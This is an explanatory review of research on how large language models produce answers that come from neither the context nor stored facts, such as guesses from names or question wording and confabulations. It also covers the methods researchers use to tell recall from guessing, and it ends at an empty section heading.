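# Model outputs that trace to neither the prompt nor stored knowledge

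## What does it mean for an answer to come from neither the prompt nor stored knowledge?

A large language model is a program that continues text piece by piece, using patterns learned in training and held in its numerical parameters, or weights. Its answers to questions usually have an identifiable basis. Some come from the context, which is everything the model receives when it answers, including the question, the instructions and any documents. Others come from stored facts, which are specific pieces of information that the model can produce from its weights alone. An answer has neither basis when the model guesses from a surface feature of the question, joins fragments into something that no source contains, or makes up a detail. Such answers are unsourced, and they can be right or wrong.

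*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) separates four ways in which models complete sentences, using examples such as "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model could continue with "Sweden" because a document in the context gives the birthplace of Lindgren, the children's author, or because its weights hold the fact. It could also produce the same word when its weights hold nothing about Lindgren, by continuing as it would for anyone with a Swedish-sounding name. A model that makes Kye Ji-Su, another of the paper's examples, a citizen of South Korea has only the form of the name to go on, because there is no document in the context and no well-known person of that name for the training text to describe.

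Documents and memory can hide each other's influence in the same way. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (2026), a model names Paris as the capital of France whether the accompanying document supports the answer or has nothing to do with it. Researchers therefore cannot tell where an answer came from by its text alone. They have to vary the question and see what changes, or look inside the model.

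### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32). The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

Each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. An attention sublayer moves information between token positions. An MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward sublayer) then transforms each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. If h(ℓ) stands for the hidden states after layer ℓ, the update as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, without the normalisation steps, is:

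h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

A hidden state is thus a running total, the token's starting vector plus everything the sublayers have added so far. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) and many other papers call this total the residual stream. Because each sublayer adds to the total, researchers can measure a single sublayer's contribution, or overwrite it and see whether the answer changes. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A decoding procedure then takes the most probable token or draws one at random, which is why the same question can get different answers on different runs.

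In the Lindgren sentence, the model makes its prediction from the hidden state at "in", so attention has to carry information there from the position of the name. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLP sublayers as often retrieving facts.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies the hidden state h by learned weights w, adds a constant b and applies a sigmoid function to get a probability, p = σ(w·h + b). In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) train probes of this sort to tell whether an answer came from the context or from the model's weights. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain this information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Testing whether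 the model uses the information requires an intervention.

Researchers usually report the quality of a probe or detector as AUROC or F1. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. F1 applies once the detector has sorted cases into classes. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that are flagged). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

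### A fact about the subject, or a pattern about its kind

An obvious objection to the phrase "neither the prompt nor stored knowledge" is that every token a model produces depends only on the prompt, the weights and the random draw in decoding. In the guess about Kye Ji-Su, for example, the name comes from the prompt, and the link between such names and Korea comes from the weights.

This is true, which is why the distinction has to depend on what the weights hold. A stored fact concerns one subject, while a stored regularity is a general pattern, such as which names are common in which country. Such patterns can shape an answer about Lindgren even if the weights contain nothing about Lindgren.

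*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives examples of how BERT, an early language model from Google, answered when asked for the native languages of French-speaking actors. For Jean Marais it answered French, which is correct, but Jean is also a typical French name. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it answered Italian. For Orane Demazis, Sylvia Lopez and Annick Alane, it answered Albanian, Spanish and English. These errors give good reason to doubt that even the correct answer about Marais came from stored knowledge.

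The border between a stored fact and a learned regularity is not perfectly sharp. A regularity can be as narrow as "people called Lindgren are Swedish". If a model holds both this regularity and the fact about a particular Lindgren, both favour "Sweden", and it may be impossible to tell which produced the answer. A case is clear only when the weights hold nothing about the subject, which is why invented names are so useful in experiments.

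Some answers that appear in neither the prompt nor the training text can be worked out from rules. If a user asks for the sum of 572 and 120,523, the answer, 121,095, is not in the question, and a model is unlikely to have memorised it, but the rules of addition determine it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules that a model could learn (their example is 572 < 120523), from arbitrary facts, such as what a certain Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule determines. They see no statistical reason why a model should hallucinate systematic facts, and they point out that people often classify mistakes about them as errors of reasoning or arithmetic.

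Deductions from stored facts also count as derivations. A model that has stored Lindgren's country of birth and the capital of Sweden can name the capital of the country where Lindgren was born, even if no training text combined the two facts. An answer counts as derived if the premises determine it, as two numbers determine their sum. A birthplace guessed from a name doesn't count, because the name only makes that birthplace likely.

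Likelihood is arguably a basis too, and often a decent one. Poerner and colleagues grant that name-based guessing scores high on the benchmark they study, since people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. There would be little wrong with answering "probably Sweden, going by the name", but a bare "Sweden" looks exactly like recall. A reader who takes it for recall will trust the answer about Ceccaldi just as much.

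### Having a source and being right

Whether an answer had a source and whether it is right are separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sourced** | "Sweden" for Lindgren, recalled as a stored fact | "Thomas Edison" for the inventor of the light bulb, recalled from training text that repeats the error |
| **Unsourced** | "French" for Jean Marais, guessed from the name | "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, guessed from the name |

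*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the Edison example. Edison improved the light bulb, but the misconception that he was its sole inventor is common in training text, and a model can learn it like any other claim. The weights then store a specific but false claim about him. A lucky guess is the reverse case, a correct answer with no source in the prompt or the weights, and it counts the same as recall in an accuracy score.

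In practice the answers to the two questions are correlated. Brink and colleagues used their probe to compare the source a model had used with the source it needed. When the answer was in the weights and the context held only an irrelevant passage, relying on the passage raised the error rate by up to about 70 percent. Relying on the weights when the answer was in the context raised it by only about 30 percent. Models still made many errors when they used the right source.

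*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds documents that support an answer, whether or not the model ever saw them. A different model that gave the same answer would get the same supporting documents. Contributive attribution finds what produced the answer, by testing whether the model would have answered differently if a given document had been missing from its training data. In the paper's example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. A training document contributed to this answer if, without it, the model would have said "at least 3,000 kilometers". It did not contribute if the model would only have changed the units and said "3,475,000 meters".

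Worledge and colleagues limit contributive attribution to training documents. Brink and colleagues treat it as a choice between context and weights, and source attribution means this broader question of what an answer came from. An encyclopedia entry on Jean Marais fully corroborates the answer "French", yet it may have had no part in producing it. If BERT based its guess on the name, deleting every text about Marais from its training data should leave the guess unchanged, while deleting the texts about other people called Jean would be more likely to change it.

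Unsourced answers fall into three kinds, which shade into one another:

- A cue-based guess follows a stored regularity that a surface feature triggers, such as a name or the wording of the question (Saynova and colleagues mention "London" as a completion of "Adam Doe was born in", where the phrase "was born in" does all the work).
- A blended answer combines elements of the context, or of several stored facts, into something that none of them states, as when a model in *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) takes the country of Honda from an irrelevant passage, joins it to a question about a language and answers "Japanese".
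- A confabulation is a confident, specific answer given where the model has no accessible fact.

### Where the usual categories leave them

Most of the literature discusses such answers as hallucinations, which Huang and colleagues divide into two types. Factuality hallucinations conflict with the real world or make claims that nobody can verify. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context or the rest of the answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, still uses this division.

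Faithfulness and factuality errors are both defined by comparing the finished text with something else, not by how the model produced it. "Italian" for Ceccaldi and "Edison" for the light bulb are both factuality errors, although the first is a guess and the second is a mistake learned from training data. "French" for Marais is correct, so it fits neither category. Huang and colleagues do discuss a name-based guess, in which a model summarises a news item about a Dr. Kim and adds that Kim is from South Korea. They list it under societal biases in training data, as a cause of hallucination rather than a type. Brink and colleagues describe faithfulness errors as misuse of the context and factuality errors as errors in internal knowledge, which leaves no category for an answer, correct or mistaken, that isn't based on specific knowledge.

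"Confabulation" is a possible term for such answers, but researchers on language models define it in incompatible ways. They borrowed the word from clinical use, where it means a false account that a person produces to fill a gap in memory, with no intention to deceive.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception. The researchers asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an older open model, about the function of the stard10 protein, which transfers lipids. The model answered that it inhibits the mTOR pathway, and further samples linked it to cell migration, meiotic recombination and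 lipid metabolism. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also uses the word "confabulation" for answers that lack supporting knowledge and contradict each other from sample to sample.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify errors by whether they persist. They call an error a confabulation if the model stays wrong, and never expresses uncertainty, under every rewording, instruction and decoding setting they try. If any of these brings out the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", or misrecalled answer, because the model could produce the fact but did not on this occasion.

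The two definitions come from papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. They agree on a model that gives a different wrong answer every time, but they disagree on Farquhar and colleagues' leading example, in which a model sometimes correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names it as KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues call this a confabulation. Under Kim and colleagues' later test, the occasional correct answer makes it a semantic illusion. The definitions also disagree on the Edison misconception, which Kim and colleagues' test counts as a confabulation if it survives every rewording, but which Farquhar and colleagues exclude by name.

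*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) gives a third definition, which doesn't depend on variation or persistence. Marín converts questions and answers into vectors and counts an answer as a confabulation if its vector falls outside the region where on-topic answers to the question lie. Invented institutions and mechanisms count as confabulations. "Sydney" as the capital of Australia does not, however the model arrived at it, because it lies in the same region as "Canberra".

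These definitions all test for symptoms rather than directly for the absence of a fact, which the plain sense of the word requires. The choice of symptom determines which errors a detector can find. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, measure how much the meaning of an answer varies between samples, and they acknowledge that their method is therefore not suited to errors that a model has learned and repeats every time.

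## How can one tell whether a fact was stored?

Researchers can't yet list the facts stored in a model's weights, so they infer whether a fact is there from the model's answers, its training data or its hidden states. A single correct answer may be a lucky guess, and a single wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing, as *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) points out.

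### Consistency across paraphrases

The simplest improvement is to ask the same question in several ways. A model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Defining Knowledge* to ask what it would take for a model to know a fact, and they adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models.

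One of the five, from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, equates knowledge with true belief. Lucky guesses are true as well, but Sartwell holds that a guess is not a belief, because a belief has to fit into a system of related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into conditions that a researcher can check. A model knows a true proposition p if:

- it has high confidence in p, compared with the alternatives;
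- it has high confidence in everything that follows from p;
- it has high confidence in nothing that implies that p is false.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed this test on the proposition that platypuses are mammals. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that they lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Many people would fail in the same way. The standard seems too strict for deciding whether a model has stored one fact, since the weights could store that fact along with the overly broad generalisation that mammals do not lay eggs.

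According to Fierro and colleagues, most studies that probe models for knowledge use a much weaker test, crediting a model with a fact if it completes a single sentence about it correctly. Some researchers also check paraphrases, but not implications. Saynova and colleagues count a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. This removes answers that the model picks more or less at random, but not guesses that follow a pattern, because a rule such as "Swedish-sounding name, therefore Sweden" gives the same answer however the question is worded. Saynova and colleagues collected 8,352 predictions about invented names in which GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, met the same standard.

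### Popularity

Models recall a fact more reliably the more often their training text repeats it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured this in *NanoKnow* using nanochat, a family of small models whose training corpus is public. All but the smallest models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answer appeared in more than 50 documents as on questions whose answer appeared in one to five.

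Few developers publish their training data, so Saynova and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in it. They examined 1,209 facts from the CounterFact dataset that researchers had used to study recall because GPT-2 XL completes them all correctly. They judged 365 of these facts too obscure for the model to have memorised, and found that it probably relied on surface cues for 510.

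For a single fact, the proxy can err in both directions. Page views are counted per article, so an obscure detail about a famous person looks popular. Models also lose facts during training. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps and found that it forgot some facts while learning others.

A fact's obscurity is much weaker evidence that a recent model didn't store it than it was for GPT-2 XL. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could supply a fact when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. Gemini-3-Pro supplied 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth.

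### Invented subjects

If the subject does not exist, there is no fact about it to store. Saynova and colleagues therefore fill their question templates with names from a generator. This test comes closer to certainty than any other, but it can still fail if a generated name belongs to a real person, or resembles a real person's name closely enough to make the model retrieve facts about that person.

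The larger difficulty is applying the result to real people. Tests with invented names show that a model guesses nationality or language from names, but they show that it did so for Daniel Ceccaldi only if we assume that the model treats obscure people and non-existent people alike.

### Searching the training data

For a real subject, a researcher with access to the training data can look for the fact there. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (*OLMoTrace*, 2025) built a tool that does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which were trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the data, keeps those with the rarest words and retrieves up to ten documents for each. A search takes about 4.5 seconds because the index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Liu and colleagues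 warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it.

A document may contain the answer to a question without answering it. Gu and colleagues searched nanochat's corpus for the answers to questions that people had typed into Google. For 73.9 percent of the questions, at least one retrieved document contained the answer. That fell to 66.2 percent after a second language model checked whether the documents actually answered the question. One false match was for a question about who Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about. The dataset's answer is Rihanna, but the document mentioned her only as someone Icelandic artists had worked with.

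Even a relevant document does not prove that the model learned the fact. On the questions that passed the check, the best nanochat models gave the exact answer only 25 percent of the time.

A missing match is also inconclusive, because a word-for-word search misses the same information when it is worded differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this for code. After the researchers renamed the variables in a snippet, OLMoTrace found only short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. The search seems to have missed little in nanochat's case, since one of the models correctly answered only 0.8 percent of the Google questions for which it found no supporting document. Those few correct answers could be guesses or could come from documents that the search missed.

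### Tracing influence

Influence functions aim at what a text search leaves out, namely whether a document affected the answer. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed one training example and trained the model again. The score of a training example z for a question and answer z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes as the weights change, and H describes the curvature of the average training loss. A high score means roughly that learning z also makes the model better at predicting z′.

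Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a version called TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training corpus. They compared it with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. But when the researchers trained the model one step further on single passages from each method, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percent on average, and BM25's raised it by 0.83 percent. Many passages that state a fact therefore affect the model's answer less than passages that do not.

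In one case, the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the most influential passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a political science professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may not know the person and may be guessing from associations between names and nationalities. They also traced 1,592 answers marked wrong. For 28.5 percent of these, they found a passage that stated the model's answer, often because the answer was actually correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset had "comedian". A much larger share of the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer.

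This test would be nearly ideal if the scores were reliable, but the formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the scores by retraining small models. They removed the sentences that carry a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained a second model on the rest. A fact counts as learned from those sentences if the first model ranks the correct answer above every alternative and the second does not. On average, the examples with high influence scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact.

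Retraining is the most direct of these tests, but few can afford it for a large model, and its results still need interpretation. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Christoph and colleagues (2025) in which models recalled facts even though no matching text mentioned the subject and answer together. Christoph and colleagues attribute this to transfer from related facts and to answer priors, a tendency to favour certain answers that amounts to guessing.

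### The rewording test

Kim and colleagues' test, which separates misrecalled answers from confabulations, needs no training data and no access to the weights. Let c₀ be the original prompt for a question Q, and V(Q) a finite set of other conditions that ask for the same thing without adding hints. Let r(c) be the model's response under condition c. Each response is correct, expresses uncertainty or commits to a wrong answer. If r(c₀) is correct, the question does not count as an error. Otherwise it gets exactly one of three labels, where c ranges over c₀ and everything in V(Q):

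| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Misrecalled answer | r(c) is correct for at least one c |
| Expressed uncertainty | r(c) is correct for no c, and expresses uncertainty for at least one |
| Confabulation | r(c) is wrong and expresses no uncertainty for every c |

Kim and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI tools and combined them with four instructions. Three instructions are to give only the answer. The fourth, which they used in only one of their two labelling schemes, lets the model answer "I don't know" if uncertain. They also used five decoding settings, one that always takes the most probable token and four that sample with different amounts of randomness. The combinations make 600 conditions per question.

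*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) includes the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The original prompt therefore yields "BMW", so the label depends on the model's answers under the other conditions. These do not include "Who makes the Volvo B58 bus?", because "bus" would be a hint. If "Who is the manufacturer of the Volvo B58?" yielded "Volvo" in one sampled response and the model answered "BMW" everywhere else, the label would be "misrecalled answer". If that one response were "I don't know", the label would be "expressed uncertainty", and if it were "BMW", the label would be "confabulation".

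A question counts as a confabulation only if the model gives no correct answer under any condition, so one response in hundreds can change the label. Adding variants can turn a confabulation into a misrecalled answer but never the reverse, because later failures don't cancel a correct answer. (It can also turn a confabulation into expressed uncertainty, as happened to most confabulations when Kim and colleagues added the fourth instruction.) The confabulation rate is therefore an upper bound on the share of questions for which the model cannot reach the fact.

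Labels based on about ten paraphrases agree with those based on all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues recommend ten as the default.

Stable labels can still be wrong, and the main worry is that the model guessed correctly by luck. Half of the misrecalled questions got a correct answer on at most 17 percent of the variants for Gemma and 13 percent for Llama. A model that lacks the fact but has a 5 percent chance of guessing it on each try would succeed at least once in ten independent tries with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and in 30 tries with probability 79 percent. Answers to paraphrases are not independent, so the real figures are probably lower, but guessing is easier when a question has few plausible answers, such as one about nationality. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases do not make the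 correct answer more probable on average, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses.

The upper bound therefore applies to facts the model cannot reach, not to guesses. Some guesses are counted among the misrecalled answers, and a guess that is right the first time, like "French" for Jean Marais, is left out of the test.

### Facts that a model stores but does not state

The rewording test also gives models no surrounding text or time to reason, both of which help them recall facts. Calderon and colleagues tested both on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, with eight responses to each question. They count a fact as encoded if a model usually gets it right in at least one of two tasks. In the first, the model continues the Wikipedia text from just before the answer. In the second, it reads the same text and then answers a question. They count a fact as known only if the model usually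 answers all four questions about it correctly without that text. Two of these questions ask for the fact in its original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning before answering let reasoning models recover 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Since the questions need no chain of deductions, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

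The encoding figures may be somewhat too high. A model could use a hundred words of an article about a band to narrow down the possible answers and guess. The researchers tried to prevent this by selecting facts that the text does not give away. Running the same test on facts more recent than the training data would show how well that worked. The figures may also be high because encyclopedia facts are relatively prominent.

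Small models lack many facts. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Brink and colleagues found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled only about half of the Wikipedia entities in their sample. A confabulation label is therefore better evidence of a missing fact for the small models that Kim and colleagues studied than it would be for a model like GPT-5.

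Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between two styles of phrasing and found no significant effect, which seems to conflict directly with the rewording test. However, they compared performance across the whole set of questions, while Kim and colleagues look for any success on a single question. Both findings can hold if rewording helps on some questions and hurts on as many others, leaving the overall results unchanged.

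Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. Calderon and colleagues found that when models could choose the answer from a list, they did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition emerge at different points in training.

Gekhman and colleagues looked for stored facts in the hidden states. They took about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They then measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one gets the higher score:

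K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

The Volvo question had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. When the answers were ranked by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" came above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K = 3/8. A probe trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, so K = 1.

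Across all questions, the probe's K was on average 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than the K from the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Rewording the question a feasible number of times is unlikely to bring out such an answer.

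The probe may not always detect a stored fact. The name Volvo is in the question, so a probe could favour "Volvo Buses" without any information about the bus. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing types of question that are hard to guess and by ranking all the candidates for each question, which is a stricter test than judging single statements. A high K could still partly reflect how plausible an answer is.

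### What "no stored fact" can mean

A researcher can take "not stored" nearly literally only when the subject is invented. For a real subject, it has to mean that nobody could get the model to produce the fact under a stated set of conditions. This weaker sense is enough for calling an output a confabulation, but the strength of the claim depends on the conditions. The claim is fairly strong for an obscure subject if the training data contain no relevant document and the model fails under many wordings, with and without reasoning. A single wrong answer is very weak evidence.

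An answer can also be unsourced even when the model has stored the relevant fact. If Gemma has stored who makes the B58 bus, its answer "BMW" still did not come from that fact, and may well come from confusing the bus with BMW's B58 engine. Showing that a fact is absent from the weights rules it out as the source of an answer, but if the fact is present, researchers have to examine how the model produced the answer to find out whether it used the fact.

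## How do models guess from surface cues?

A model with no stored fact about a subject may still give the same answer under many wordings of the question. GPT-2 XL did so with three people whom Saynova and colleagues had invented:

- It completed "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" with "Ukraine", going by the form of the name.
- It completed "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada", a likely continuation of that phrase whoever the subject is.
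- It completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell", which is part of the name.

Researchers call these three cues person-name bias, prompt bias and lexical overlap. All three can also lead to correct answers, so they can raise a model's score on a test of knowledge.

Poerner and colleagues measured how much names helped BERT on LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts. They first deleted questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12 percent of all questions and 81 percent of those about manufacturers. They then asked BERT in which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three guesses. The smaller version of BERT scored 29.2 percent on the full benchmark, 22.3 percent after the first step and 20.2 percent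 after the second.

The remaining questions were probably not just harder, because the score of one BERT variant fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent. This variant received a vector learned from the subject's Wikipedia links and text in place of the subject's name.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied how the wording of a question affects BERT's answers. The researchers built a dataset in which all the possible answers to a type of question are equally common. The five most common correct answers to each type accounted for only 8 percent of the questions, but BERT gave one of its own five most common answers to 52 percent. When the researchers hid the subject of each question, the distribution of BERT's answers stayed similar for more than half of the question types (a correlation above 0.6). These results describe whole sets of answers, so they do not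 show that BERT ignored the subject in any particular case.

On LAMA's questions about where people worked, BERT answered correctly 11 percent of the time with the prompt "x used to work in y" and 40 percent of the time with "x was born in y". The second prompt did better, even though it is about birthplace, because the places that BERT associates with its wording happen to match the benchmark's answers better.

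### Sorting guesses from recall

Saynova and colleagues combined these ideas in PRISM, a method for collecting clear examples of recall and guessing from a particular model. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, and to two sizes of Llama 2, released in 2023, so the results describe models that are now old. PRISM uses three criteria:

1. **Fact completion.** The prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the prediction is of the right type, such as a place for a question about birth. A prediction of "the" fails.
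2. **Confidence.** The prediction passes the paraphrase test (top three for at least five wordings). If it appears for only one, it counts as an unstable guess.
3. **No reliance on cues.** The model is likely to have memorised the fact, and no filter detects a surface cue that could explain the prediction.

The name filter resembles Poerner and colleagues' but accepts any of the model's top ten answers. The wording filter replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checks whether the prediction is still among the top ten. The overlap filter checks whether the prediction appears in the subject's name. For memorisation, the researchers use their page-view measure with a threshold of 1,000.

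The criteria separate four scenarios, shown here with examples from GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | How the researchers selected examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentence cut off before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" |
| Guesswork | Obscure real subject, prediction appears for one paraphrase | "Joseph Clay was originally from": "Ohio" (correct: Philadelphia) |
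| Heuristics recall | Invented subject, at least five paraphrases, one type of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" |
| Exact fact recall | Popular real subject, at least five paraphrases, no cue, correct | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" |

Guesswork and heuristics recall both produce answers that trace to neither the prompt nor stored knowledge. Rewording the question exposes only guesswork, because guesses are unstable. The guess "Ohio" soon changes to another answer, while "Japan", which comes from a heuristic, stays the same.

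The threshold for confidence is looser than it sounds. A prediction has to appear for five templates, which is all of them for birthplace but less than a third of the 16 for country of origin. A prediction can also be in the top three with a low probability.

The filters also miss some cues. For invented subjects, GPT-2 XL made 1,771 predictions that met the confidence criterion without triggering any filter. It connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, possibly confusing them with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. More than half of the 1,771 predictions were about capitals. The name filter does not apply to these, although the sound of a town's name may well suggest a country.

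### Following an answer through the model

PRISM was a response to two influential studies of how models recall facts. Both intervene on the computation while the model completes a sentence.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing. It compares three runs of the model on the same sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

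1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

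The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability that restoring it brings back:

IE = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

A large effect means the restored state carries information the model uses to produce the answer. Repeating the third step for every token and layer maps where this information is.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL assigned to the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP sublayers' contributions at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP sublayers in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject and attention later copies this information to the end of the sentence.

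Attention knockout tests the copying. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it on sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". An attention sublayer scores each earlier token and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much information it takes from each token. Setting a token's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the sublayer takes no information from that token.

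The researchers blocked the last token's connections to the subject in several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 XL) and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They then did the same for the other words. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60 percent, and blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent.

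Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps. First, early MLP sublayers add many attributes to the hidden state of the subject's last token. Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the end of the sentence. Finally, attention there extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

### The CounterFact audit

Both studies analysed only sentences that the model completed correctly, and treated these completions as recall. For GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues used the 1,209 facts from CounterFact that Saynova and colleagues later audited.

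The audit detected a surface cue in 510 facts, of which 335 had only a wording cue, 155 had only a name cue and 20 had both. Of the 365 facts that the model was unlikely to have memorised, 172 had a cue. About 478 facts, or 40 percent of the dataset, are popular and have no detected cue.

These figures are uncertain in both directions. A filter shows only that a cue could have produced the answer. GPT-2 XL may well have stored the fact that Apple makes MacApp, but the audit flags it because "a product created by" suggests Apple anyway. On the other hand, some of the 478 may be unstable guesses, since CounterFact has only one wording for each fact and the confidence test needs several.

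The corrupted run of causal tracing gives some independent support. If a model recalls a fact about a subject, adding noise to the subject should make the answer less likely. In 22 of the 1,209 cases it made the answer more likely, and the wording filter had flagged 18 of these. One prompt ended "is affiliated with the religion of", and its answer was always "Islam". The researchers also found prompts that give the answer away, such as "professionally plays the sport of ice", which a model can complete with "hockey" without knowing anything about the player.

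### What guessing looks like inside the model

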